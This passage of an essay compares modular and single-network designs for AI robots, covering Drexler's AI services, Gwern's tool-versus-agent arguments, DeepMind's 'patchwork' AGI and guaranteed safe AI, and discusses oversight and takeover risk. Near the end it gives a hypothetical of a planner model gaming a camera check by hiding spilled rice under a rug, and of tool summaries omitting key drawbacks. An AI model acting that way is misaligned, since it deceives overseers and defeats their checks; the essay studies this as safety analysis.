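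Customers may also insist on parts that an inspector can certify. Industrial robots already have emergency stops and speed limits that work independently of the program doing the job, so a manufacturer can change the program without recertifying the emergency stop. A factory or hospital would probably want the same of a robot with a learned policy. The robot would then need a separate safety system, but the rest of its software could still be a single network.

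Drexler expected AI to mix neural and symbolic methods more as it moved from laboratories into products. He noted that researchers have good reason to study networks on their own, because a simple system reveals more about what networks can do. Engineers prefer reliable components and combine as many kinds as the job requires. If he is right, products will be less monolithic than research benchmarks suggest. Speech recognition is a counterexample, because its products began as hybrids and research moved them towards single networks.

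### Services or agents

Drexler's report makes the fullest case that advanced AI need not be one unified system. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is a growing collection of services that each do a limited task, such as translation or engineering design. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything without any single service having to.

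If a household robot met a kind of laundry it couldn't fold, a development service could gather recordings from thousands of robots, train a folding skill, test it and send it out as a finished product. The robot would then use the skill without modifying itself. Drexler argues that separating learning from use in this way allows thorough testing before release. He also argues that specialisation is efficient because many bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another. People lose little, for example, by learning organic chemistry and financial management separately.

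Language models have weakened that last argument, because a single model now translates, summarises and writes code, and its general training helps with each task. But Drexler defines services by what they do and leaves open how they work inside, so a world of AI services could still be monolithic, with one network supplying hundreds of them.

The best-known case for the other side is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay mainly argues against an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that AI should work like Google Maps, offering options and leaving people to act. It mentions Drexler's report only in a list of links, but its two arguments apply to any plan that relies on limited tools under human control.

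The first is economic. A step that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole process can go. If a person takes as long to approve a robot's plan as the robot takes to carry it out, even an infinitely fast robot would only halve the total time. Competition therefore pushes companies to remove the person. Drexler replies that speed matters mostly for small, immediate decisions. For important plans, quality matters more, and people could choose among good options prepared by an AI system. A surgeon using a robot would still decide whether to operate, but nobody would need to approve each grasp.

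Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to try next. A collection of random arm movements might contain no successful grasp, so a system that only studies the collection can't learn to grasp. An agent can repeat its most promising attempt, vary it and improve. Gwern adds that an agent can always do as well as a tool by not acting, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back.

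Neither argument favours a single network over a system of parts. Google's combination of a reasoning model and a VLA is a modular agent, and a speech recogniser can be a single network without being an agent. Gwern's agents also use outside software, databases and memory. The essay does give a reason to expect fewer hand-written parts, because it recommends learning wherever programmers now rely on rules of thumb. TiPToP has several such rules, including its default grasps from above and the way it relaxes its collision thresholds. Replacing them with learned components would still leave a system of parts, but people would have written less of it.

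Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more recent version of the distributed view, in which AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent divides up a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The patchwork could also hire people to do physical work. Each agent might itself be a single opaque network, and many could be copies of the same one. A forecaster would then have to decide whether to count those copies as one system or many.

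### What architecture changes for safety

People can inspect a robot's explicit goal before the robot moves. If the goal is On(pill_bottle, childs_table), a person or a program can reject it. An end-to-end policy given the same instruction produces only a stream of joint commands. Software can check those commands for collisions, but it can't determine from them that the bottle contains medicine. Explicit parts also help people find the cause of an accident. Shen and colleagues, for example, traced each of TiPToP's failures to a component.

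The most ambitious safety proposals depend on this kind of explicitness. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be probabilistic. For a kitchen robot, the specification might be that the arm never presses on a person with more than a certain force, and the verifier would have to show that a plan's chance of breaking this rule is below a set limit.

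In guaranteed safe AI, the system that proposes a plan can be completely opaque, because the guarantee comes from checking the plan. A single enormous network could therefore propose every plan, but the robot would also need something outside that network to check the plans.

As with TiPToP's planner, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Let *H* be the event that the robot hurts someone, and *W* the event that the model matches the actual scene. Then

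P(*H*) ≤ P(*H* | *W*) + P(not *W*)

The verifier can make the first term tiny, but the second depends largely on perception. If the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but the vision system overlooks a hand on the table once in every thousand plans, the overall bound is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from a learned component that the proof assumes is correct. Adding a second, independent sensor might greatly reduce this risk, which a better planner would not affect.

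A more troubling possibility is that the planning component is itself misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its users want. Suppose a company trains a language model to direct a cleaning robot and rewards it whenever a camera system reports Clean(floor). The model might learn to have the robot sweep spilled rice under the rug. Every instruction would be in plain English, and the camera system would report Clean(floor). Someone who read the instructions would notice, but people may not read them, and a more capable model could achieve the same result through steps that each look reasonable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar point about tools that recommend actions. A tool's summary can leave out the drawback that matters most to people, and the more people trust the tool, the less carefully they check it.

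Splitting a system up limits what each part can do by itself. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises Drexler's view that a service with a narrow enough task has little reason to take over the world to complete it. A folding skill that receives a shirt and returns a folded shirt is that narrow, but a general planner that stores the user's goals and past conversations and directs every other component is not. If most of a modular robot's intelligence is in its planner, nearly all the problems of aligning a single powerful network remain, and the planner can act physically through the other modules.

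Having many parts can also make it harder to assign blame. Tracing a failure is manageable with TiPToP's handful of components, but Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with large networks of agents that choose their own partners. A combination of these agents may cause harm that nobody could have predicted by testing them one at a time. They also describe the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is divided among so many parties that it may be impossible to say which agent, or which company, was at fault.

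They also point out that most alignment methods assume a single system that a developer can test before release. A patchwork might have no release date, because its abilities would grow as agents joined and learned to work together. They propose watching for groups of agents that solve problems no member can solve alone, and keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure. They also propose having people approve what the agents produce before it affects the real world, but Gwern expects competition to remove this kind of human checkpoint.
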